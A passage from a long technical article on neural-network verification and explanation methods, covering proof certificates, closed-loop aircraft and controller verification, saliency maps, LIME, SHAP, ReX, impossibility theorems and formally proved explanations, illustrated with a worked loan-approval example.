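A stronger safeguard is to make the verifier produce a certificate that a separate program can check. For a refutation, the counterexample is already such a certificate. For a proof, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses a certificate that records how the verifier split the problem into cases and, for each case, lists multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction.

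For the two-ReLU network that we checked by hand, the claim was that f stays below 2.5, so a counterexample would need f ≥ 2.5. When z₁ and z₂ are both at least 0, f equals 2x₁. Multiplying the input limit x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 then gives f ≤ 2, which is a contradiction. The checker repeats this arithmetic for each of the three cases and confirms that together the cases cover every input. It doesn't need to reproduce how the verifier chose the cases or found the multipliers, so it can be a much simpler program that people can inspect closely. If a bug in the verifier leads to a false proof, a correct checker will reject the certificate.

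Certificates can be very large, because a hard proof may involve millions of cases and the verifier records many intermediate bounds. Isac and colleagues delete the bounds that the final proof doesn't use. Depending on the benchmark, this made certificates 37% to 82% smaller on average and reduced average checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

Few verifiers currently produce certificates, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a long-term goal. Certificates would be especially useful for tools such as Vibecheck, which an AI agent mostly wrote. Vibecheck had no incorrect results in the main track, but buyers would have more reason to trust a certificate than a clean record in one competition. A certificate covers only the network as a mathematical function, so it does not rule out rounding errors in the deployed program.

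### The machine around the network

Each of the aircraft proofs that made Reluplex known concerns a single piece of advice. But whether two aircraft collide depends on a closed loop, in which the network gives advice, the pilot responds, the aircraft moves and the network gives advice again.

To prove a closed loop safe, a tool starts with a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds. It bounds the network's output over that set, uses the equations of motion to bound the states that can follow, and repeats. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four tools attempted 12 problems of this kind.

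One of the problems was VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. It uses nine networks with 100 ReLUs each, one for each possible piece of previous advice. In the test, another aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below, and the pilot's own aircraft is descending towards it. They must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. For each piece of advice, the rules allow the pilot a choice of accelerations. Two of the tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, tested two ways of choosing and reached the same verdicts:

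| Initial descent, feet per second | Pilot always takes the middle option | Pilot always takes the option that brings the aircraft closest |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Safe | Safe |
| 22.5 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 25.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 28.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

At an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, the same networks are safe if the pilot responds in one of the two ways and unsafe if the pilot responds in the other. At 25.5 feet per second, even perfect advice would sometimes fail, because the pilot can accelerate upwards by at most a third of gravity, or about 10.7 feet per second squared. If the aircraft starts 129 feet above the other and immediately pulls up that hard, it still loses 29.5 feet in two seconds. The remaining gap of 99.5 feet is too small to count as safe. Checking the networks alone could not have revealed this. Even the "safe" verdicts are limited, because a real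 pilot might mix the two ways of responding.

The assumed update rate can also change the result. Three tools proved that one controller brings a pendulum into a safe range within half a second and keeps it there for the next half-second, provided the controller updates its output 20 times a second. In the fourth tool, immrax, which modeled the updates as continuous, the same controller missed the deadline.

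Errors in the bounds accumulate from one time step to the next, just as they do from layer to layer within a network. For a small four-rotor drone, CORA proved the required property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour and had to split the starting states into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking each starting range to a hundredth of its width. In a spacecraft docking problem, simulations suggested the controller was safe, but no tool could prove it for the full range of starting states.

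Training with verification in mind helps here too. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single states. But none of the controllers in the competition had more than a thousand units. The proofs also depend on the equations of motion, so they may not hold if a gust of wind or a worn motor makes the real machine behave differently.

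## How do explanations without guarantees work, and how do they mislead?

Unlike a verifier, an explanation method needs no stated property to check. Methods vary widely in how they decide which parts of an input mattered, and the differences are easiest to see on a rule simple enough to understand completely.

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income (A) and either savings (B) or a guarantor (C). One applicant has all three. The bank would refuse her if she lost her income, or if she lost both her savings and her guarantor, but it would still approve her if she lost only one of those two. These facts fully describe how the rule treats her, so we can check each method's answer against them.

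### Gradient saliency

A gradient saliency map shows how steeply a network's score for a class changes as each pixel changes. The slopes for all pixels come from one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients averages each pixel's slope along a straight path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. Grad-CAM uses the slopes at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map. Guided backpropagation discards negative slopes at every ReLU during the backward pass.

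A slope describes only the effect of very small changes. If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, the loan rule becomes A × (B + C − BC). For our applicant, the slope is 1 for A and 0 for both B and C. Her savings and guarantor therefore look irrelevant, although she would not get the loan if she had neither. Integrated gradients, starting from an applicant with none of the three, gives 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

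### LIME

LIME approximates the network near one input with a model simple enough to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* to work with any classifier, since it only needs to run the classifier and record the outputs.

It first makes many altered copies of the input. For a text, it removes words. For a photograph, it hides superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It runs the classifier f on every copy x′, and then looks for a simple model g, usually a weighted sum, that makes the following total as small as possible:

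sum over all copies of π(x′) · (f(x′) − g(x′))², plus Ω(g)

The weight π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) penalizes g for using many features. The weights in g are the explanation. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism with 92.4% accuracy. LIME's explanation showed that the classifier relied on a quirk of the collection that would not help with other documents.

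In the loan example, suppose LIME counts all eight possible applicants equally. The best weighted sum then has a weight of 3/4 on A and 1/4 each on B and C. If closer copies count for much more, the weights approach 1, 0 and 0, the same as the gradient. Both sets of weights describe the rule correctly, but over neighbourhoods of different sizes, and users rarely have a reason to prefer one size. LIME usually works from a random sample of copies, so its weights can also change from run to run. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such uncertainty.

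### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. A method called SHAP applies them to a model's input features. We start from the average output over a population, reveal the applicant's features one at a time, and record how much each one changes the expected output. These changes depend on the order of the features, so we average over all orders.

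Suppose each of the three features is present with probability 1/2, independently of the others, like three tosses of a fair coin. Before we know anything about the applicant, her chance of approval is 3/8, because half of all applicants have an income and three quarters of those have savings or a guarantor. Knowing only that she has A raises the chance to 3/4. Knowing only B, only C, or both makes it 1/2, and knowing A together with either of the others makes it 1. The six possible orders then give these changes:

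| Order | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B, A, C | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| C, B, A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Average | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The three averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 5/8, exactly the difference between her result, 1, and the average, 3/8.

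It would be natural to read the 1/12 for savings as a small effect, so that losing them would slightly hurt her chances. In fact, losing them makes no difference while she has a guarantor and costs her the loan if she doesn't. A quite different model would produce the same three values. Take the score

−1/4 + (11/12)A + (1/6)B + (1/6)C.

This model also gives her a score of 1, with Shapley values of 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12, but losing her savings would always lower her score by 1/6. Shapley values also depend on the population. If every applicant had an income, A would get a Shapley value of 0, although she would still be refused if she lost her income.

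Galinkin (2022) notes in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that calculating exact Shapley values is NP-hard. With d features, there are 2^d subsets to consider. In practice, software estimates the values, often by assuming that features vary independently.

### ReX and degrees of responsibility

Hana Chockler, a computer scientist at King's College London, came to the study of explanation from formal verification. According to Chen (2024), in *Explaining AI with the help of philosophy*, she spent her doctorate studying how to be sure that a verification method had checked what people wanted it to check. She now sees this as an early form of the problem of explanation: "how do we explain a positive answer?" She heard a talk by Joseph Halpern, who was working on a mathematical definition of causes. This led her to write a paper with him and her supervisor, Orna Kupferman,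 that described verification in terms of causes and gave each cause a number.

Chen illustrates responsibility with someone who walks home in the rain and is also splashed by a car. Removing only the rain or only the car would still have left her wet, so by the simplest test neither was a cause. Under Halpern's definition, we can change something else first, and if we remove the car, the rain becomes decisive. The rain's responsibility is 1/(1 + n), where n is the smallest number of other changes needed to make it decisive. With one car it is 1/2, and with ten cars it is 1/11.

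For the loan applicant, income has a responsibility of 1, because losing it alone reverses the decision. Savings and the guarantor each have a responsibility of 1/2, because each becomes decisive only after we remove the other.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes how Chockler's tool ReX uses this idea to explain image classifiers. ReX divides the image at random into four rectangles and covers them with a filler value in every possible combination, which takes 14 new runs of the network. It works out each rectangle's responsibility from which combinations still get the original answer. Then it divides each of the most responsible rectangles into four, and continues until the pieces have fewer than ten pixels or share the same responsibility.

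A single division can fail to show which parts of the image matter. If the object is in the centre, for example, all four quarters may matter equally. ReX therefore repeats the process with 20 random divisions and averages the results. Finally, it covers the whole image and uncovers pixels in order of responsibility until the network gives the original answer.

With a common classifier on ImageNet photographs, the uncovered pixels made up 3.3% of the image on average. When Chockler and colleagues applied the same uncovering step to other methods' rankings, they needed 4.9% of the image for Grad-CAM, 6.5% for LIME and 67% for KernelSHAP, a general-purpose version of SHAP. A smaller set contains fewer pixels that the network didn't need, but other sets may also be enough for the same answer. In a photograph of a bus with a person in front of it, the rear tyre was enough for the answer "bus",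 and so was the front tyre with a sliver of the rear one.

Even accounts of ReX differ in how they define responsibility. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) bases responsibility on the smallest set of parts that is enough for the original answer. If that set has five parts, each has a responsibility of 1/5. Income and savings are enough for the loan, and so are income and a guarantor, so all three features would get 1/2.

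ReX does run the network to check that the uncovered pixels are enough to produce the same classification when filler covers the rest. It doesn't check other backgrounds, which a provably sufficient explanation would have to account for. An image that is 97% filler is also unlike anything in the training data. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses ReX to compare classifiers, acknowledges that virtually every image the tool creates has this problem.

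### When methods disagree

These are the results for the loan applicant:

| Method | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| LIME, all applicants weighted equally | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley values | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Responsibility, 1/(1 + n) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every method ranks income first, but one gives it twice as much importance as savings, another gives it five and a half times as much, and a third gives savings none. On real models, the methods often disagree even about the ranking.

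Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree. They applied six methods to models trained on four datasets: records of criminal defendants, loan applications, news articles and photographs. The defendants' records had only seven features, but for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked those features in broadly opposite orders for several defendants. On the news articles, they compared the 11 words that each method ranked as most important, and for most pairs fewer than one word in ten had the same position in both lists.

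On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both ranked superpixels, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation). But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, and 21 said they had often encountered such disagreements. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, people either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

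In the loan example, each number is correct by its own definition, so the disagreement does not prove any method wrong. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that the problem is the question "which features are important?". Methods that give such different answers cannot all be measuring the same thing, and the papers that introduce them rarely explain what the numbers measure. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree more. This would spare users from choosing between methods, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

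### Explanations that hide bias

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, studied a dishonest supplier who wants to hide a model's discrimination from a regulator. Using data on 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants, they built classifiers that decided purely by race or, for the loans, by gender. They then disguised the classifiers so that the explanations looked harmless while the classifiers kept discriminating against real people.

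For every defendant and community in the test data, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first instead of race. For 91% of the loan applicants, it ranked a harmless feature above gender. For one defendant, LIME's weight on race went from −0.42 to 0. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. The simplest disguise moved race or gender out of first place in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, but a more complicated one succeeded in only about 70%. The classifiers disguised against SHAP also matched the originals' decisions only 75% to 91% of the time.

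The attack works because LIME and SHAP explain a model largely from its outputs on artificial inputs, which often look unlike real data. Researchers have proposed defences, as in *SHLIME* (2025). A regulator who can see the real decisions could detect this kind of bias more simply by comparing outcomes by race, without any explanation method.

An explanation can also be manipulated by changing the input. Slack and colleagues cite earlier work showing that imperceptible changes to an image can alter its saliency map at will, and that some explanations change sharply while the network's answer stays the same. So even a proof that the answer is locally robust would not guarantee that the explanation is robust.

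### Saliency maps that survive random weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until all the weights were random. In another, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the labels but did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

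When the network's weights were randomized, plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training.

Integrated gradients gave a more confusing result. Once the top layers were random, the pattern of positive and negative values bore almost no relation to the original, but a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the map. The method multiplies each slope by that pixel's difference from a blank image, so the picture shows through whatever the weights are. For example, a white digit on a black background stays visible because the background pixels are multiplied by zero.

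A later paper, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that all the methods it tested that leave the slopes unmodified responded to random weights, which fits the original result on guided backpropagation. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation also passed when the images were built so that the researchers knew which object determined the label. Failing the original test is therefore a reason to distrust a method on similar tasks, but not on every task. A map that looks sensible is still weak evidence, because an untrained network can produce one too. This matters because, as Galinkin notes, some people trust a model more when it comes with an explanation, even an incorrect one.

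### What attributions cannot establish

Many people use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. For example, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes how a study of clinical trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

Their theorem shows why this inference is unsafe. It covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the model's average output on some comparison data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

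If a model's only feature is income, completeness requires income's attribution to equal the model's output minus its average output on the comparison data. Suppose two such models both give an applicant a score of 0.6 and both average 0.4. One model's score rises with income near hers, and the other's falls. Income gets an attribution of 0.2 in both, so the attribution doesn't show whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score. We could also produce any other attribution by changing a model's scores only for people whose incomes are far from hers, because that moves the average without changing how the model behaves near her income.

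The theorem extends this to many features and to any two kinds of local behaviour, as long as the models are flexible enough, as ordinary ReLU networks are. In the worst case, someone who sees only the attribution can do no better than guess whether the output rises or falls with a feature, or whether it responds to the feature at all.

Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one very simple family of curves, they proved that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the attributions with what happened when they moved a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method did well on images. It is more reliable to state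 exactly what one wants to know, change the feature and run the model many times.

Another theorem, proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), is that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies mainly on the ratio. A complete and faithful ranking must put income above the ratio for the first model and below it for the second, while a stable ranking must keep the same order for both.

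Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the Shapley values of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie when features are interchangeable. The instability doesn't make a ranking wrong for the one model a bank uses. But if the bank tells an applicant that her income was the main reason for a refusal, an explanation of another model trained on the same data might have ranked her debt first.

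### When an explanation carries information

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove a broader result in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, first published in 2025 and substantially revised in November 2026. They imagine a user who starts with a set of models she considers possible and rules some out after seeing the prediction for one input. They call an explanation informative if it lets her rule out more models and there is some chance that this leaves fewer possible combinations of predictions on a random sample of other inputs.

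By this standard, a user learns nothing about a model's other predictions from common explanations unless she also knows that the model is simple. The results cover gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 30,000 and no missed payments", together with the share of matching cases that get the same answer. A counterfactual is an altered input that gets a different answer. Several of the results concern decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions it can use to reach an answer.

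| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the user knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | slopes are limited and cannot change quickly |
| SHAP | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | a tree of any depth or any continuous function | the tree's depth is limited |

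We can take any smooth model and bend it within a tiny region around the applicant to give it any gradient we like there, without changing its predictions for any finite list of other people. We therefore can't infer anything about those predictions from the gradient alone. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, as long as their number is finite.

How much a user can learn from Shapley values depends on what they already know about the model. In the loan example, a user who knows only that the model produces a score cannot tell the bank's rule from the weighted sum with the same Shapley values. If they also know that the model is a yes-or-no rule on three independent fair-coin features, they can recover the bank's rule exactly, because no other such rule gives this applicant Shapley values of 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12.

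Günther and colleagues therefore recommend reporting information about the model's complexity or stability with the explanation. For most large neural networks, nobody has useful limits on how fast the output can change. Networks designed for certification, such as the one Hu and colleagues trained on ImageNet, do have such limits.

Explanations can still be useful despite this result. Günther and colleagues make an explicit exception for exploring data and debugging code, where an explanation can help as a hint and an occasional wrong hint may do little harm. They are concerned about safety-critical and legal uses, where people expect to be able to rely on the explanations.

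Günther and colleagues also use a strict standard, counting only what an explanation rules out with certainty. If training rarely produces models whose behavior changes sharply around one applicant, an explanation could still make some conclusions more likely. They leave that possibility to future research, and their theorems cover only tabular data, not images or text. Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does not help much, at least for SHAP and integrated gradients.

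Two kinds of explanation are informative even for very complex models. The first is an anchor without exceptions, where every input that fits the rule gets the same answer. The second is a counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest one. This guarantee is equivalent to local robustness, because every input closer to the original must get the original answer. In practice, programs find counterfactuals by heuristic search, which cannot rule out a nearer one.

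## Can an explanation itself be proved correct?

An anchor without exceptions is a mathematical statement about a model, so someone can try to prove it. Joao Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev and colleagues have worked on such proofs since about 2019. Marques-Silva argues in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) that explanations without proofs can mislead people by leaving out features that a decision depended on, and that high-risk uses therefore need explanations with proofs.

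His criticism extends to models that people usually consider readable, such as decision trees. The loan rule approves an applicant who has an income and either savings or a guarantor. A tree for this rule might check for income, then savings, and then, if there are no savings, a guarantor. If an applicant has an income and a guarantor but no savings, her path through the tree includes all three checks. It therefore includes her lack of savings, although the bank would have approved her with or without them.

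### Sufficient and contrastive explanations

Suppose a model κ gives the answer c for an input v. A set S of features is sufficient if

for every input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, κ(x) = c.

The set of all features always meets this condition, so researchers look for a minimal set, one that stops being sufficient if we remove any feature. Such a set is called a sufficient or abductive explanation, and it answers the question "why this decision?"

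A contrastive explanation answers the question "why not a different decision?" It is a minimal set T of features for which

there is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside T, and κ(x) ≠ c.

A loan applicant has an income (A), savings (B) and a guarantor (C). Her income and savings ensure approval whether or not she has a guarantor, so {A, B} is a sufficient explanation, and so is {A, C}. {B, C} is not, because someone with savings and a guarantor but no income would be refused. The contrastive explanations are {A} and {B, C}, because she would be refused if she lost her income, or if she lost both her savings and her guarantor.

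Every sufficient explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, we could reverse the decision by changing only features outside the sufficient set, which the definition of sufficiency rules out. The sufficient explanations are exactly the minimal sets of features that overlap every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. Programs use this relationship to list every explanation of both kinds.

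### Finding an explanation with a verifier

For neural networks, *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) considers only inputs within a distance ε of the original. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient then becomes a local robustness problem with some inputs fixed, which any complete verifier can solve. The paper's algorithm starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time, running the verifier after each to find out whether the network's answer can now change. If it can, the algorithm fixes that feature again; otherwise, the feature stays free.

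The algorithm, applied to the loan rule with no limit on distance, first frees A, finds that the bank could refuse the applicant, and fixes A again. It then frees B, finds that A and C still guarantee approval, and leaves B free. Freeing C as well would allow a refusal, so C stays fixed and the result is {A, C}. If the algorithm had tried C before B, the result would have been {A, B}.

The algorithm needs to check each feature only once. Freeing more features makes the answer easier to change, so a feature that had to stay fixed earlier must still stay fixed later. A network with n inputs therefore needs at most n verifier runs, which is five for one of the aircraft networks and 784 for a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels. If the verifier times out on a feature, the algorithm keeps that feature fixed, so the final set is still sufficient but may include unnecessary features.

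A minimal explanation may not be the smallest. Suppose the bank also approved all its existing customers, including our applicant. Being an existing customer would then be a sufficient explanation by itself, but an algorithm that freed that feature first would still return two features. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* proves that finding the smallest explanation of a neural network is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which most theorists believe is harder than NP-complete. Even checking that a proposed set is sufficient means ruling out every counterexample, as a robustness proof does.

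The problem is much easier for neural additive models, which add up the outputs of separate small networks, one per feature. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), the number of verifier runs needed to find the smallest explanation of such a model grows only in proportion to the number of features. The loan rule shows why if we write it as a score, with two points for income, one each for savings and a guarantor, and approval at three points. Our applicant has four points, so she would still be approved if she lost one. We find the smallest explanation by freeing features in order of how many points she could lose from each, starting with the fewest.

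### Network sizes and times

Before 2023, researchers could compute such explanations only for networks with about 20 ReLUs. Huang and Marques-Silva computed them for the aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLUs, by limiting the distance and using the Marabou verifier.

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) save time by merging units that behave similarly. They bound the error that merging introduces, so any set of features sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a check on the smaller network doesn't show whether a feature can be freed, they restore some of the merged units. This reduced the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 31 to 20 minutes for CIFAR-10, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs.

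Another approach is to reuse work between verifier runs, since all the runs concern the same network and input and differ only in which features are fixed. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* presents FaVeX, a tool that reuses earlier case splits and begins each search for a counterexample where the previous search ended. These are its average results on handwritten digits:

| ReLUs | Radius | Images tested | Pixels kept fixed, of 784 | Time per image |
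|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 100 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| Roughly 25,000 | 0.25 | 10 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| Roughly 230,000 | 0.25 | 3 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The results for the two larger networks use a modified definition of an explanation. With the standard definition, the largest network took about four hours per digit, and the verifier found no counterexamples. It kept 452 pixels fixed only because it ran out of time on each one. The modified definition lets undecided pixels vary in later runs, which makes counterexamples easier to find. With it, the verifier found that the answer could change for 207 pixels and left 249 undecided. Fixing both groups still guarantees the answer, but a reader can give more weight to the 207.

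Testing every pixel separately and freeing all the ones that pass would be faster, but it can give a false result. In the loan example, freeing either savings or the guarantor is safe, but freeing both is not. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses CROWN's straight-line bounds to free many pixels at once safely. The bounds limit how much each pixel can reduce the network's margin against another class. FAME can free a group of pixels if their combined reductions leave every margin above zero, much as the applicant could lose one point without changing the decision.

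On one traffic-sign network, FAME kept 322 pixels fixed and took 7.4 seconds, while the earlier tool VeriX+ kept 338 fixed and took 185 seconds. On a deeper CIFAR-10 network, exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's main procedure took about 32 minutes per image and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, but Boumazouza and colleagues report that the complete method freed an average of 241. By either figure, more than half of the image had to stay fixed.

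### Checking other methods against proofs

Formal methods can also show how often unproved explanations are wrong. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) tested LIME, SHAP and Anchor, a program that searches for anchors by sampling. The models, trained on 62 tabular datasets, were lists of if-then rules, boosted trees (which add up the scores of many small decision trees), and small neural networks with two-valued weights. For LIME and SHAP, the researchers treated the features whose weights supported the decision as the explanation. An explanation counted as correct if its features forced the model's answer.

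They then repeated the test without impossible inputs, such as a husband who is unmarried. To do this, they extracted rules from the data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married", and ignored counterexamples that broke them. The table gives the average percentage of correct explanations before and after this change:

| Method | Rule lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
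|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchor | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

Many of the apparent errors therefore depended on people who could not exist. The test was also stricter than what the methods are designed to do, since LIME and SHAP assign weights to features without guaranteeing a set that is enough to produce the decision, and Anchor allows some exceptions. But a loan officer who reads "these features explain the decision" may well assume that those features were enough to produce it, and for LIME and Anchor that assumption was often false even after the correction.

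For models of this size, computing time is a poor reason to prefer an unproved explanation. For the neural networks, a formal explanation took about 0.2 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds for LIME and 183 seconds for SHAP. On boosted trees, SHAP was faster, taking 6 milliseconds compared with 80 for a formal explanation.

Bassan and colleagues found that Anchor's explanations were sufficient for 25% of digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of CIFAR-10 photographs. For another sampling method, SIS, the figures were 22%, 6% and 0%. Both methods were much faster than the formal method on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and both are designed to find only nearly sufficient sets.

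### The dispute over Shapley values

Marques-Silva and his colleagues also argue that Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one sufficient explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

One of Marques-Silva's examples is a function of four features, each 0 or 1. It returns 1 for the inputs 0111 and 1010 and for all four inputs that start with 11, and it returns 0 for the other ten. For the input 0011 the answer is 0. There are two sufficient explanations, features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 4 together. If all sixteen inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are:

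| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | −0.125 |
| 2 | Yes | −0.333 |
| 3 | No | 0.083 |
| 4 | Yes | 0 |

Feature 3 is irrelevant but gets a larger score than feature 4, which is relevant. Feature 4 gets zero because its effects cancel out. If we know feature 1, learning feature 4 raises the expected output from 1/8 to 1/4, but if we know feature 2, it lowers the expected output from 1/8 to 0. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can receive the largest score.

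A defender of Shapley values can reply that using a different definition of importance is not an error. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four properties that only Shapley values satisfy together. For example, the scores must add up to the total to be explained, and interchangeable features must get equal scores. None of the four requires a feature outside every sufficient explanation to score zero. Feature 3 also affects the function's output on other inputs. Changing it turns 0101, which gives 0, into 0111, which gives 1.

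Marques-Silva responds that decision-makers care about the order of the features. Someone who trusted this ranking would look into feature 3 and ignore feature 4, although changing features 1 and 4 together would reverse the answer. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) still cite Shapley values as a prime example of explanations that lack rigour.

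Both sides can accept the arithmetic, but they disagree about what readers should learn from a score. The critics are right that a Shapley value is a poor guide to which features keep a particular decision from changing. Their examples prove that misleading rankings are possible, but not that they are common in the models people use.

We can keep Shapley's formula and change what it measures. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes how the scores depend on the value assigned to each set of known features. SHAP uses the model's expected output. If we instead assign 1 to every sufficient set and 0 to every other set, the four features score 1/6, 2/3, 0 and 1/6. An irrelevant feature then always scores zero, because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient. However, calculating these scores exactly may require a separate proof for each of many sets.

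### Long explanations and impossible inputs

A correct explanation may still be too long to use. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that people struggle to reason about many things at once, and few people could learn much from a list of 457 pixels. Better verifiers would shorten some explanations by settling the undecided pixels, but 207 of those 457 pixels had real counterexamples.

Probabilistic explanations are shorter because they allow exceptions. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) calls a set of features sufficient if the answer stays the same with a chosen probability when the other features vary at random. In the coin-toss population used for the loan rule's Shapley values, income alone gives a 3/4 chance of approval. This explanation uses one feature instead of two, but it is wrong for a quarter of the applicants it covers. That share depends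 on the assumed population. Huang and Marques-Silva doubted in 2023 that anyone would find a practical way to compute such explanations for deep networks.

Ruling out impossible inputs also shortens sufficient explanations. On census records, Yu and colleagues' extracted rules reduced the average size of the smallest explanation for neural networks from 7.5 features to 3. Contrastive explanations grew from 1.4 features to 2.15, because some of the shorter ones had relied on impossible inputs.

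The extracted rules were about 99% accurate on new data, so a proof that uses them can fail for the rare person who doesn't fit one. Yu and colleagues therefore list the rules behind each explanation so that a person can check them. A shorter explanation can also leave out something important. If everyone with savings had an income, savings alone would be a sufficient explanation for our applicant's approval. That explanation would be correct but would omit the income that the bank requires.

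For images, researchers usually limit how much the other pixels can change instead, which excludes many unrealistic inputs and makes verification manageable. But the explanation then identifies only the pixels that have to stay fixed to prevent small changes elsewhere from altering the network's answer. If the network is already robust to changes within that limit, no pixel has to stay fixed and the explanation is empty.

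This matters for the network that recognised pneumonia by a mark in the corner of the X-ray. If no change of up to 8/255 per pixel altered its answer, its formal explanation at that radius would be empty, so it would not reveal the mark. A larger radius might reveal it, but the proof would be harder and more of the image would probably have to stay fixed.

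## What evidence is there that unproved explanations are useful?

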